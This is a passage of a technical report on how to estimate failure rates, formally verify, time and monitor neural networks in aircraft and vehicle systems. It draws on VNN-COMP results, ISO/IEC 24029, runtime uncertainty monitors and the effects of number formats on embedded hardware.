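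The assessor also can't use the simple confidence limit that plain sampling provides. The estimate is unbiased only if the random steps explore each level perfectly, which they don't in practice. The scores must also worsen as inputs get closer to a failure. If a rare kind of sticker makes a confident network fail abruptly, inputs near that failure score no worse than others, and the algorithm may discard them at the first level.

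### Bayesian safety validation

Multi-level splitting reduces the number of tests, but 100 million is still far too many if a flight simulator has to render an image for each one. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for such cases. The method requires only each test's pass or fail result, so it also works without the network's scores.

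The method uses importance sampling, in which the assessor tests dangerous conditions more often than they occur in operation and then weights the results to correct for this. If low sun accounts for 1 per cent of approaches in operation but half of those in the test, each failure in low sun counts as 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02 of a failure. It is hard to know in advance which conditions are dangerous. Moss and colleagues learn this during the test by fitting a surrogate, a statistical model that takes little compute to run and predicts from the conditions whether the real system will fail.

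The case study is a neural network that detects runways in simulated camera images. Each test has two parameters, the descent angle (1 to 7 degrees) and the distance to the runway (0.1 to 4 nautical miles). In each round, the algorithm chooses three new tests. One is where the surrogate is least certain, another is on the predicted boundary between success and failure, and the third is inside the predicted failure region. All three choices favour conditions likely in operation. The simulator renders the images, the detector processes them, and the algorithm refits the surrogate to all the results so far.

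Finally, the algorithm divides the two parameters into a grid of 500 by 500 points and evaluates the surrogate at each. The estimated failure probability is

Σ p(x) · g(x) / Σ p(x), summed over all grid points x,

where p(x) is how likely the conditions are in operation and g(x) is 1 if the surrogate predicts a failure and 0 if not. This takes 250,000 evaluations of the surrogate but none of the simulator.

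Moss and colleagues report that their method gave more accurate estimates than existing sampling methods with "orders of magnitude fewer samples". In tests on artificial problems with known answers, the existing methods had 252,500 samples per run, and plain sampling could not produce an estimate on one problem. The surrogates shown in the paper for these problems used 999 samples. Xwing, which developed the runway detector, was using the method in 2023 to supplement its evidence to the FAA for an autonomous cargo aircraft.

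However, this method estimates the failure rate from the surrogate's predictions. If the detector fails in a narrow band of angles that no test covered, the surrogate will probably predict success there, and the estimate will be too low. The binomial confidence limit doesn't apply because the algorithm chose the tests deliberately.

The method also needs much more computation as the number of parameters grows. If adding rain, fog, sun angle and runway wear brought the total to six parameters, a grid with 500 points for each would have more than 10¹⁶ points. Moss and colleagues suggest other sampling schemes for such cases. The time to fit the surrogate also rises with the cube of the number of tests. The method therefore suits a system that a few parameters describe well and that takes a lot of computation to run.

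### How a formal proof works

Unlike these methods, a formal method can show that a failure is impossible for a defined set of inputs. The user specifies the set and a condition on the outputs, and a program called a verifier either proves that every input in the set produces an output that meets the condition or tries to find one that doesn't.

A network with two neurons is enough to show how the main techniques work. Its input x lies between −1 and 1, and its output is

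y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x),

where ReLU, the most common activation function, replaces negative numbers with zero. The property to prove is that y never exceeds 1.5. This is true, since y is simply the size of x without its sign and never exceeds 1.

With a solver encoding, the verifier translates the network and the opposite of the property into equations and inequalities, then passes them to a general-purpose solver to search for a solution. Each ReLU has two cases, on (the output equals the input) and off (the output is zero). If x is positive, the first neuron is on and the second is off, so y equals x and cannot exceed 1.5. If x is negative, the first neuron is off and the second is on. No case has a solution, which proves the property.

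In abstract interpretation, the verifier passes the whole set of inputs through the network at once, in a simplified form such as a range. Here each neuron's output is between 0 and 1, so the sum is between 0 and 2. This calculation is fast and never leaves out a possible output, but it includes impossible ones because it ignores that the two neurons cannot both be on. The upper bound of 2 is above 1.5, so the result is inconclusive. Practical verifiers use more precise shapes than ranges, such as the straight-line bounds of CROWN, the algorithm behind the two cryptographic systems described earlier.

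Branch and bound combines the two ideas by splitting the problem when the bounds are too loose and calculating new bounds for each part. For x between 0 and 1, the second neuron is always off, so y lies between 0 and 1. For x between −1 and 0, y has the same bounds. The verifier has therefore shown that y stays below 1.5 with two quick calculations, without searching through all the cases.

A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved holds. It is complete if it always reaches a definite answer, given enough time. Range calculations without splitting are sound but incomplete, as the example shows. Branch and bound can be both sound and complete for ReLU networks, at least in exact arithmetic.

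The computation required grows because, in the worst case, each neuron that could be either on or off doubles the number of cases to check. With 300 such neurons, there can be about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. Usually many neurons are settled, meaning they stay on or stay off for every input in the set, but a larger set leaves fewer settled. Extra layers also make the bounds looser, because errors in one layer's bounds carry into the next.

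The number of inputs separately affects how much computing verification takes. Halving the range of each of five inputs creates 32 smaller problems, which is manageable. Doing the same for the 3,072 values in a small colour image creates about 10⁹²⁵, so verifiers for images generally split on neurons instead of inputs.

### Formal methods in ISO/IEC 24029

ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, gives a methodology for using formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. According to ISO's draft of the third part, which covers statistical methods, formal methods can demonstrate that a system keeps its performance under "locally varying conditions", and statistical methods can explore those conditions more widely.

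The draft lists part 2 as a normative reference, so anyone applying part 3 must also follow some of part 2's content. The draft also recommends formally describing the expected perturbations, including their variability and intensity, at inception. An applicant who has written such a description for a formal proof can therefore reuse it for statistical tests.

Both parts also address changes in arithmetic. Moving a network to an embedded processor can change the precision of its numbers or the order of its calculations, so a proof about the original network may no longer apply. The draft requires assessors to account for both changes where relevant, and refers to part 2 for the details.

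### What current verifiers can prove

The annual competition VNN-COMP runs verifiers on the same problems, using cloud servers of equal cost. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), ranks seven verifiers on 16 main sets of problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 2,575 problems. It combines CROWN's bounds with branch and bound and runs on a graphics processor.

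In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results for 13 verifiers on 3,373 problems in 24 main sets. α,β-CROWN won again and solved 3,164 problems (94 per cent), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The organisers changed the problems, so the difference between this total and the previous year's does not measure progress.

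The table shows the winner's 2026 results on eight of the sets. The time limits are averages per problem.

| Task | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of learned controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 90 seconds | 12 of 12 |
| Output limits of "lattice" networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 10 minutes | 32 of 32 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 2 minutes | 186 of 186 |
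| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 6 minutes | 62 of 62 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| Larger photographs (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 seconds | 177 of 200 |
| Full-size photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 minutes | 18 of 18 |
| Small photographs, transformer networks | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |

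A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The verifier solved every problem for VGG-16 but only 62 per cent of those for transformers with less than a thousandth as many parameters. Transformers contain more complicated functions than ReLU, and the problem sets also differ in difficulty. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the transformer and CIFAR-100 sets, left out problems that a basic version of CROWN could prove, while some VGG-16 problems alter only a single pixel.

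Branching accounts for much of the success. The organisers included a simple verifier that searches for a counterexample and then calculates bounds, without splitting the problem. It solved 46 per cent of all the problems. On ACAS Xu, it proved 54 of the 139 true properties, while α,β-CROWN proved them all. When researchers introduced the ACAS Xu problems in 2017, verifying some of them took days or never finished. α,β-CROWN now solves many of them in about two seconds.

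Developers can make verification easier through certified training, which penalises a network for loose bounds as well as for wrong answers. Ladner and colleagues describe six image classifiers trained this way, each with 10,000 properties to check. The verifier α,β-CROWN decided 95 per cent of the 60,000 properties within 1,000 seconds each. The other 2,994 took about 35 days of computing time in total and remained undecided.

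Such training appears to reduce accuracy, especially when it covers larger changes. One classifier, trained to withstand changes of 2 levels out of 255 in every pixel value, was right on 84 per cent of CIFAR-10 images and provably robust on 66 per cent. The same design trained for changes of 8 levels was right on only 57 per cent and provably robust on 35 per cent.

### Errors in the verifiers

Verifiers have bugs, like other software. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN gave one wrong or unsupported answer and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94. Another verifier reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, 77 more than the winner, but that set contains almost no false properties that could expose an unsound proof. The same verifier gave ten wrong or unsupported answers on other sets.

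Rounding causes subtler errors, because many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic but computers round each result. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one type of hardware but not on another. When they accepted violations within a tolerance of one millionth, the number of wrong answers rose from 0 to 19 for one verifier and from 2 to 20 for another. An applicant can reduce this risk by proving the property with a margin, so that a small rounding error cannot reverse the result.

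Running a second, independently written verifier is another safeguard, and writing one now takes less work. The runner-up in 2026, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 problems with no wrong answers on the main sets. Its developers created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In the longer term, the organisers aim to require verifiers to output proofs, which would let an assessor check the result without trusting the verifier.

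### Whether formal methods scale

Many authors say formal methods cannot handle realistic networks. In 2018, Webb and colleagues wrote that complete verification did not scale to common image classifiers with hundreds of inputs. In 2023, Durand and colleagues described verifiers as slow, limited to small ReLU networks and unable to scale to real aerospace models. *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) argues that formal verification is infeasible for most realistic, state-of-the-art networks because networks can have billions of parameters. The National Academies make a similar claim.

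For local properties, which concern small changes to one input, the 2018 and 2023 claims are out of date. Verifiers now handle networks with 138 million parameters and 150,000 inputs, as well as several types of network that do not rely on ReLU alone. Seven verifiers solved all 62 problems on the remaining life of aircraft parts, which the aerospace company Collins supplied as a realistic use case for future avionics. The claim about billions of parameters still stands, because no network in the competition was that large.

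However, a local property may cover only very small changes to the input. In one set of 100 problems, a robot's camera moves or turns slightly while pointed at an object. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of them, but the movements were as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. When changes are large enough for a driver or pilot to notice, the property may be false and therefore impossible to prove. In a set based on German traffic signs, where every pixel could change by a limited amount, the winner found counterexamples to 36 of 45 properties and proved none.

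Verifiers can prove properties of the whole domain for networks with few inputs, even when the networks are large. The controller problems cover every state within fixed limits, and the lattice problems cover the full range of both inputs for networks with up to 67 million parameters. Some ACAS Xu properties also cover large regions of the possible aircraft positions and speeds. None of these networks has more than six inputs.

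More computing time wouldn't make it possible to prove that a camera's network detects every No Entry sign, because nobody knows how to define mathematically the set of all images that contain one. Covering the space of possible images with local proofs isn't feasible either. If each proof allows a change of one level in 255, covering every possible CIFAR-10 image would take more than 10⁶⁰⁰⁰ proofs.

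An assessor can instead obtain local proofs for a random sample of images, but the formula for plain sampling then applies again. Showing that fewer than 2 × 10⁻⁴ of images lack a proof would require about 15,000 images, and every proof would have to succeed. At 100 seconds each, the proofs would take one computer at most 17 days, which is feasible. However, even the best of the six certified classifiers was provably robust on only two thirds of its test images.

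Formal methods are therefore realistic for a component that receives a few numbers, such as distances and speeds. For a camera-based component, they can support a claim about sensor noise or small deliberate changes to the image, but evidence about weather and unfamiliar scenes still has to come from sampling.

### Proving the rest of the system

Mitra and colleagues survey ways to obtain a guarantee for a camera-based system without verifying its network against every possible image. Their main example is an aircraft that steers along a taxiway. A network estimates the aircraft's position from camera images, and a conventional controller corrects its course. The goal is to prove that the aircraft never leaves the taxiway.

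In one approach, engineers model the camera and network as a table of measured error rates. If tests show that the network reports "left of centre" in 3 per cent of cases when the aircraft is on the centreline, that error has a probability of 3 per cent in the model. A program called a probabilistic model checker then calculates the chance that the aircraft eventually leaves the taxiway. The result can include confidence intervals for the measured rates, but it is valid only if the test images represent actual operation.

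Another approach is a perception contract, which limits how far the network's estimate may be from the truth. Suppose engineers prove that the aircraft stays on the taxiway as long as every position estimate is within one metre. The proof concerns only the controller and the aircraft's motion, which involve few variables, so established methods can handle it. Contracts can also allow larger errors in some positions than in others. Researchers have used them to find the ranges of ambient light and sun angle in which an automated landing system is safe.

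Engineers can also connect the network to a second one that generates images. One set of problems in VNN-COMP uses a generator that produces taxiway images from four numbers: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two values for changes in the surroundings. The combined network has only four inputs, and α,β-CROWN solved all 60 problems. The proof covers every image the generator can produce, but a real camera may record a puddle or a shadow that the generator never produces.

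These approaches reduce the computation needed for the proof by moving the uncertainty about images into an assumption, which the applicant must then support with tests. For the one-metre contract, the applicant would need about 30,000 independent tests without a violation to show that the network exceeds the limit in fewer than one case in 10,000. The system cannot simply check the contract during operation, because the check would require the aircraft's true position.

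## Selecting by execution time in operation

A system in operation has no true answers to compare its outputs with, so it cannot count its errors. Engineers can add a runtime monitor, a function that runs beside the model and flags outputs that the system should not rely on, using signs such as low confidence or an image unlike the training data. Verification before deployment can take days, but a monitor must finish before the system has to act. The braking aid processes ten images a second, so its network and monitor together have at most 100 milliseconds per image.

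### Average and worst-case execution time

The worst-case execution time is the longest time a program can take on given hardware. It can be far above the average. *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices* (Swami, 2026) shows this for an image classifier run on a small Nvidia computer board with a deadline of 100 milliseconds. The table gives the times on the board's main processor.

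| Other work on the board | Mean time | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5 ms | 18.6 ms |
| Processor 25 per cent loaded | 33.4 ms | 111.4 ms |
| Processor 75 per cent loaded | 73.7 ms | 122.1 ms |
| Processor, memory, disk and radio loaded | 104.0 ms | 165.1 ms |

With the processor 25 per cent loaded, the mean execution time is a third of the deadline, but at least one result in 100 is late. At ten images a second, that is a late result about every ten seconds. The classifier's outputs were identical under every load, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the delays. On the board's graphics processor, the 99th percentile of execution time stayed below 11 milliseconds throughout. That version also used different software and a different number format, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the hardware.

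The braking aid needs 6 detections among 12 images in 1.2 seconds, so late results would greatly increase its chance of missing the sign. Suppose the network has a 10 per cent chance of missing the sign in each image, independently of the others. If one result arrives too late to count, the chance that the aid misses the sign rises from 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ to 3.0 × 10⁻⁴, which is above the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴. If every image takes 165 milliseconds, only seven results arrive in time and that chance rises to about 15 per cent.

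A 99th-percentile execution time gives no limit on the slowest 1 per cent of results, so certification needs an upper bound as well as measurements. In *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures*, Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues (2026) find this bound by static analysis, without running the program. Their tool, ACETONE, converts a trained network into plain C code, and a second tool, OTAWA, calculates the most processor cycles each layer could take. For a network based on the image classifier GoogLeNet, the bound was 2.90 × 10¹⁰ cycles on one core, which would be 29 seconds at a billion cycles a second. Dividing the work among four cores reduced the bound by only 8 per cent, because two early layers that were not divided account for 83 per cent of it.

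Cores that share a memory also delay each other. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues allow for this with a margin rather than a detailed analysis. When they ran the code on a four-core chip, one of ten measurements of a particular layer was far above the other nine, and a test with fewer measurements could easily have missed it. OTAWA does not support that chip, so they calculated the bound for a different processor and could not compare it with the measurements.

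### A budget for ten images a second

Suppose one pass through the network takes 15 milliseconds and the deadline is 100 milliseconds. The table shows what the main runtime scores would require if the passes ran one after another.

| Score | Passes | Time for the passes | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output entropy | 1 | 15 ms | Almost none |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 30 | 450 ms | The outputs of the passes |
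| Ensemble of five networks | 5 | 75 ms | Four more sets of weights |
| Distance from the training data | 1 | 15 ms | A summary of the training data, or stored examples |
| Conformal prediction | 1 | 15 ms | One threshold |

Computing entropy adds almost nothing to the network's 15 milliseconds because it takes only a few operations on the outputs. Thirty dropout passes take 450 milliseconds, far beyond the 100-millisecond deadline, which allows at most six. The ensemble of five networks takes 75 milliseconds, leaving only 25 for reading the camera, preparing the image and combining the results. If 15 milliseconds is an average and the worst case is 25, the ensemble can take 125 milliseconds and miss the deadline.

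Running passes in parallel would save time if the hardware had spare capacity. Engineers can also run a slow check less often. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) examines monitors for driving systems that produce a new plan every 100 milliseconds. Some monitors use a language model to judge whether the plan matches the system's stated reasoning, and writing out the judgement takes most of their running time. The paper suggests that checking every plan may be unnecessary because consecutive plans overlap by several seconds. Similarly, a separate processor could complete 30 dropout passes on two of the braking aid's 12 images. That might reveal glare that affects the whole approach, but not an error on a single image.

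### What each score measures

Entropy measures how evenly a network divides its stated probability among the possible answers:

H(p) = −Σ pₖ · ln(pₖ), summed over all classes k.

If the network gives "sign" and "no sign" probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02, the entropy is 0.10. At 0.5 each, it is 0.69, the maximum for two classes. A network that is confidently wrong also has low entropy. *TRIM* (2026) points out that when an object detector misses an object, it may produce no candidate detection at all, so there is no confidence to examine.

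Monte Carlo dropout looks for disagreement between T passes with different neurons switched off. The score is the entropy of their average probabilities, p̄, minus the average entropy of the passes:

H(p̄) − (1/T) · Σ H(pₜ), summed over the T passes.

Suppose two passes give "sign" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Their average is 0.5, which has an entropy of 0.69, while each pass has an entropy of 0.33, so the score is the difference, 0.37. If both passes give 0.5, the average and each pass have the same entropy, 0.69, and the score is zero. A high score suggests that the network lacks training data for such images, whereas high entropy without disagreement suggests that the image itself is ambiguous. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) warns that the division between these two kinds of uncertainty depends on the choice of model and is not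 a property of the data.

Dropout needs no retraining if the network already contains dropout layers. In experiments on networks that label every pixel of an image, *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) found little improvement beyond 20 to 30 passes. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) adds that dropout often underestimates the uncertainty that comes from missing data, and that the result depends on the share of neurons switched off. The uncertainty estimate can therefore be too low even after many passes.

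An ensemble uses the same formula, with separately trained networks in place of the passes. Gillis and Trappenberg describe ensembles as the gold standard for the quality of uncertainty estimates. Ensembles can take less computation than dropout, because a few members are often enough. In one comparison in *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025), a single network needed 23 billion operations per input, an ensemble 93 billion and dropout 233 billion. Designs that merge the members into one network needed fewer than 24 billion. However, members trained on the same data can make the same mistakes. If the training images include no signs in low sun, every member may miss such a sign, and their outputs would then agree.

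Distance-based methods compare the network's internal activations with those that the training data produced. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance:

d(x) = √[(h − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − μ)],

where h is the list of activations for input x, μ is their average over a class in the training data, and S is the covariance matrix, which describes how the activations vary together. With a single activation, d is the number of standard deviations from the average. For 512 activations, S contains 262,144 numbers and takes up about a megabyte. Alternatively, a monitor can store many training examples and find the nearest ones, which takes more memory.

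A method that needs only one pass can still be slow because of the extra calculation. *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026) compared classifiers of dog photographs, and the plain network took 52 seconds to process the test data. Two methods that estimate how densely training data surround an input took 96 and 264 seconds. A third, which measures distance to the centre of each class, matched the plain network's 52 seconds but took almost seven times as long to train.

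A large distance shows that an input is unfamiliar, but the network may still answer correctly. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) calls unfamiliarity at best a rough proxy for error, because networks can handle some unfamiliar inputs and fail on familiar ones. For example, a distance monitor might reject a clear photograph of a new airport that the network handles correctly, and accept an ordinary photograph in which the network misses the sign.

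Conformal prediction converts a score into a set of possible answers with a guaranteed rate of coverage. Before deployment, the developer calculates 1 − p for each of n labelled images, where p is the probability that the network gave to the correct class. To cover the correct answer with probability 1 − α, the developer sorts these scores and takes the one at position

⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

as the threshold q. In operation, the system keeps every class whose probability is at least 1 − q. With 999 images and α = 0.01, q is the 990th smallest score. If q is 0.85, the system keeps every class with a probability of at least 0.15, so an output of 0.8 for "no sign" and 0.2 for "sign" leaves both answers possible.

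The guarantee holds if the new image and the labelled images are interchangeable, as they are when all are drawn at random from the same conditions. The new image's score is then equally likely to take any rank among the 1,000, so its chance of being among the lowest 990 is at least 99 per cent. That figure is an average over all images, so if low sun accounts for 1 per cent of them, the set could omit the correct answer in every low-sun image without breaking the guarantee. If the aircraft moves to a foggier airport, the images are no longer interchangeable and the guarantee no longer applies.

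### Monitors on microcontrollers

A method can need more memory than a device has, which rules it out regardless of its execution time. Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2025), in *TCUQ*, compared monitors on two microcontrollers, one with hundreds of kilobytes of working memory and one with tens. Several methods did not fit on the smaller device when the task was classifying small photographs.

The researchers' own monitor uses one pass and a short record of recent results, 16 for images and 20 for sound. It combines four signs of trouble: changes in the predicted probabilities, internal activations and label, and low confidence. They report that it was typically 50 to 60 per cent smaller and 30 to 45 per cent faster than ensembles and a related method that takes predictions from intermediate layers. Its best AUROC for separating correct from failed predictions, meaning the chance that it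 gives a randomly chosen failure a worse score than a randomly chosen success, was 0.92.

In the braking aid, however, a detector that misses the sign in all 12 images gives a steady answer, so three of the four warning indicators may not respond during the most dangerous failure. The monitor sets its threshold by ranking past scores without labels, so the threshold controls how often the device withholds an answer, not how often it is wrong. If fog makes every image harder, the threshold gradually rises. Lamaakal and colleagues averaged execution time over 1,000 runs with interruptions switched off, so their measurement does not bound the execution time on a device that is also doing other work.

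### How well monitors find errors

In *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (2024), Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues tried to replicate published results for two monitors that examine a trained network's internals to predict whether its answer is wrong. They also compared these monitors with a third tool that examines the network's internals but that nobody had used for this purpose.

- SelfChecker compares the activations in each layer with those from training, and raises an alarm if most of the selected layers point to a different class from the final answer.
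- DeepInfer works backwards from the desired output to conditions that the input should satisfy, then counts violations.
- Prophecy learns rules from the neuron values that accompany right and wrong answers.

The test covered 29 small networks for tabular data, such as bank and medical records, and one image classifier with 2.9 million parameters. The researchers reproduced SelfChecker's results on the image classifier with minor differences. They reproduced DeepInfer's results on two of the four tabular datasets. They had to modify each tool before it could run on the other's type of data.

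The comparison used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when a monitor flags every wrong answer and no right ones, and 0 when it does no better than chance. On tabular data, DeepInfer averaged 0.41, SelfChecker 0.33 and Prophecy 0.31. On images, SelfChecker scored 0.68, DeepInfer 0.63 and Prophecy 0.06. Prophecy's score rose to 0.50 when it learned from a more even mix of right and wrong answers.

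DeepInfer's scores are doubtful, however. The image classifier made 1,955 errors on 10,000 images, but the table of DeepInfer's results lists 4,401. For all 30 networks, the number of judgements listed as correct equals the number of inputs the network itself classified correctly, so the table probably shows the networks' accuracy rather than the monitor's. SelfChecker's tabular results have a similar problem, since several networks with different numbers of errors are listed with the same total.

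The replicated SelfChecker result on images doesn't have this problem. The monitor flagged 64 per cent of the wrong answers and 3 per cent of the right ones. Rejecting every flagged answer would remove 15 per cent of all answers and reduce the error rate from 19.6 per cent to 8.3 per cent among those left. More than a third of the wrong answers would still pass.

SelfChecker also took 1,353 seconds to process the 10,000 images, or about 135 milliseconds each, on a server with 48 cores. At that speed it would miss the 100-millisecond deadline. Prophecy and DeepInfer took about 3 milliseconds per image, although DeepInfer used 29 gigabytes of memory.

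Later work has produced faster monitors. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) found that, for robots controlled by a vision-language model, monitors that reuse the model's existing activations were generally the fastest and the best at detecting failures. It measured the times on a workstation graphics card. In *Drive the Thoughts*, language-model judges flagged 7 to 10 of 15 unsafe trajectories in one set, but false alarms were common in another.

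Dario and colleagues propose judging monitors by how well they reject wrong predictions. They also propose combining three types of monitor: one for operating conditions, one for unfamiliar inputs and one for signs that the model is failing. They note that researchers designed most detectors of unfamiliar inputs for models that classify whole images, and very few for models that locate objects within them. An applicant whose system uses an object detector, as the braking aid does, therefore has fewer tested methods to choose from.

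### Safety nets

If developers already know every input on which a network is wrong, a monitor doesn't need to estimate whether each output is wrong. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, published in August 2026 by researchers at the German Aerospace Center, applies this idea to two simplified collision-avoidance systems. HCAS advises pilots on turning, and VCAS advises them on climbing or descending. The correct advice comes from a lookup table that designers calculated in advance for a grid of aircraft positions and movements. A full table of this kind needs at least 4 gigabytes, but a current flight computer may have only 512 megabytes.

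The method compresses the table as follows:

1. Train small neural networks to reproduce the table's advice.
2. Run the networks on every entry in the table.
3. Store the correct advice for each entry that a network gets wrong.
4. In operation, round the current situation to the nearest entry and look for a stored correction. If there is none, use the network's answer.

The 40 HCAS networks were right on 99.65 per cent of entries on average, and the nine VCAS networks on 97.77 per cent. HCAS needs corrections for roughly 7,500 of its 2.2 million entries, and VCAS for about 810,000 of its 36 million. With corrections included, HCAS takes up 4.8 megabytes and VCAS 223 megabytes. A less accurate network would need more corrections but would be just as reliable on the grid.

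HCAS took an average of 20 microseconds on a workstation's main processor, and VCAS took 46. Both were slower on the graphics card, at 33 and 57 microseconds, because moving the data took more time than the faster calculation saved. Real collision-avoidance systems update about once a second, so VCAS could run 1,000 times slower and still use less than a twentieth of the available time. The method therefore looks practical for flight hardware, but these figures are averages from a fast workstation. An applicant would still have to establish the worst-case time on the actual flight computer, including the search for corrections.

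The guarantee of correct advice applies only at the grid points. HCAS uses 41 values for the direction of the other aircraft, which is one every nine degrees if evenly spaced. Between grid points, the system gives the advice for the nearest point, whereas the original tables interpolate. An earlier version of the method proved agreement over continuous regions, but its networks were right less often, in about 95 to 96 per cent of cases.

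Complete collision-avoidance systems would also need many more entries, because HCAS assumes that both aircraft fly at the same fixed speed. The method cannot work for the braking aid's camera network, because nobody can list every possible image with its correct answer.

### Moving a model to flight or vehicle hardware

When engineers move a network to an embedded processor, they may replace 32-bit numbers with 16-bit or 8-bit ones to save time and memory. Even in the same format, rounding makes the result depend on the order of operations. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 from left to right, but 1 if the computer subtracts first. Processors also approximate functions such as exponentials in different ways, and some round once where others round twice.

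Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, describe how to keep the original test results valid without reproducing every bit. Let y be the true value, y₁ the trained model's output and y₂ the output on the flight hardware. Then

|y₂ − y| ≤ |y₁ − y| + |y₂ − y₁|.

If the trained model has a mean absolute error of 0.053 and the limit is 0.07, its outputs can shift by up to 0.017 without exceeding the limit. Engineers calculate this margin for each metric and keep the smallest. They then run both versions of the model on the same inputs and check that the largest difference between their outputs is within that margin. This comparison is a form of differential testing, so it needs no labelled data.

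The researchers tried this on a network that estimates a helicopter's weight. The smallest margin was 0.008. They ran the first version in the table on an embedded processor and the others on an ordinary server.

| Number format | Largest change in output | Within the margin |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | 0.0000007 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point | 0.003 | Yes |
| bfloat16 (16 bits, with less precision) | 0.02 | No |
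| 16-bit integers | 0.0004 | Yes |
| 14-bit integers | 0.002 | Yes |
| 12-bit integers | 0.02 | No |
| 10-bit integers | 0.03 | No |

One 16-bit floating-point format passed and the other failed, so the number of bits alone does not determine whether a format is suitable. On a second network, which predicts loads on an aircraft, C code from ACETONE also changed the output by at most 0.0000007. Engineers can therefore use code whose execution time they can bound without losing the network's behaviour, at least for small networks like these.

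Classifiers need a different calculation because a tiny shift in the scores can reverse a close decision. Valot and colleagues calculate how far accuracy would fall if the scores moved by a given amount in the worst direction. In both cases they check the margin only on test inputs, so the change could be larger on some other input. They suggest that future work could prove the margin or bound the probability of exceeding it.

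Special-purpose chips can make networks much faster but usually change the arithmetic more. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (Faure-Gignoux, Delmas and colleagues, 2025) describes work on an open design that multiplies 8-bit numbers, adds the products in 32 bits and cuts the result back to 8 bits. The team replaced the design's original compiler, whose many transformations were hard to trace, with a simpler one intended for certification. A simulator reproduces the chip's output bit for bit, so engineers can check the exact arithmetic before they have the hardware.

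In a more detailed simulation, the chip ran LeNet-5, a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, in 9.8 microseconds, excluding the time to load and store data. A worst-case bound for the whole system would have to include that time and the time the main processor takes to rearrange the data twice between layers.

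## Trade-offs between the criteria, with a worked selection

An assessor has to apply relevance, information, computing resources and execution time together, and a method that does well on one criterion often does badly on another. The assessor can combine the criteria in two basic ways. Elimination removes any candidate that fails a requirement. Scoring gives each candidate points on every criterion and selects the one with the highest total, so strengths can offset weaknesses.

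### Elimination and scoring

Suppose the braking aid's developer has to choose a runtime monitor. One pass through the network takes at most 15 milliseconds, and the deadline is 100 milliseconds. The scores below, each out of ten, are invented. The quality of the uncertainty estimate counts for half of the total, and ease of development and speed count for a quarter each.

| Monitor | Quality | Ease | Speed | Total | Time for the passes |
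|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output entropy | 2 | 10 | 10 | 6.0 | 15 ms |
| Ensemble of five networks | 9 | 2 | 5 | 6.25 | 75 ms |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 30 passes | 7 | 10 | 2 | 6.5 | 450 ms |

Scoring selects dropout, but if the aid waited for this monitor, it would have only two results after 1.2 seconds and could never reach the six detections it needs to confirm a sign. Elimination removes dropout for missing the deadline, and the ensemble then has the higher score of the remaining two. The choice also depends on the weights, since entropy would win if all three criteria counted equally.

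Elimination can reject an excellent monitor that takes 101 milliseconds and keep a poor one that takes 99, and it doesn't rank the candidates that remain. A sensible compromise is to eliminate candidates that miss a hard limit, then score the rest. The order of the checks doesn't change which candidates remain, but starting with the easiest saves work.

A proposal for certifying low-criticality aircraft systems shows what can go wrong with scoring alone. In *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications*, Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) assessed a detector of military and civilian vehicles for surveillance aircraft by scoring four processes out of 100 and calculating a weighted total.

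| Process | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Development | 78.2 | 0.30 |
| Verification and validation | 90.0 | 0.35 |
| Quality assurance | 52.5 | 0.20 |
| Configuration management | 61.5 | 0.15 |
| Total | 74.7 | |

On their scale, 74.7 is "moderate assurance", and they conclude that the system meets the criteria for its level. But anything below 60 is "insufficient" on the same scale, and quality assurance, which includes monitoring the system after certification, scored 52.5. That score could have dropped to 30 without changing the overall rating.

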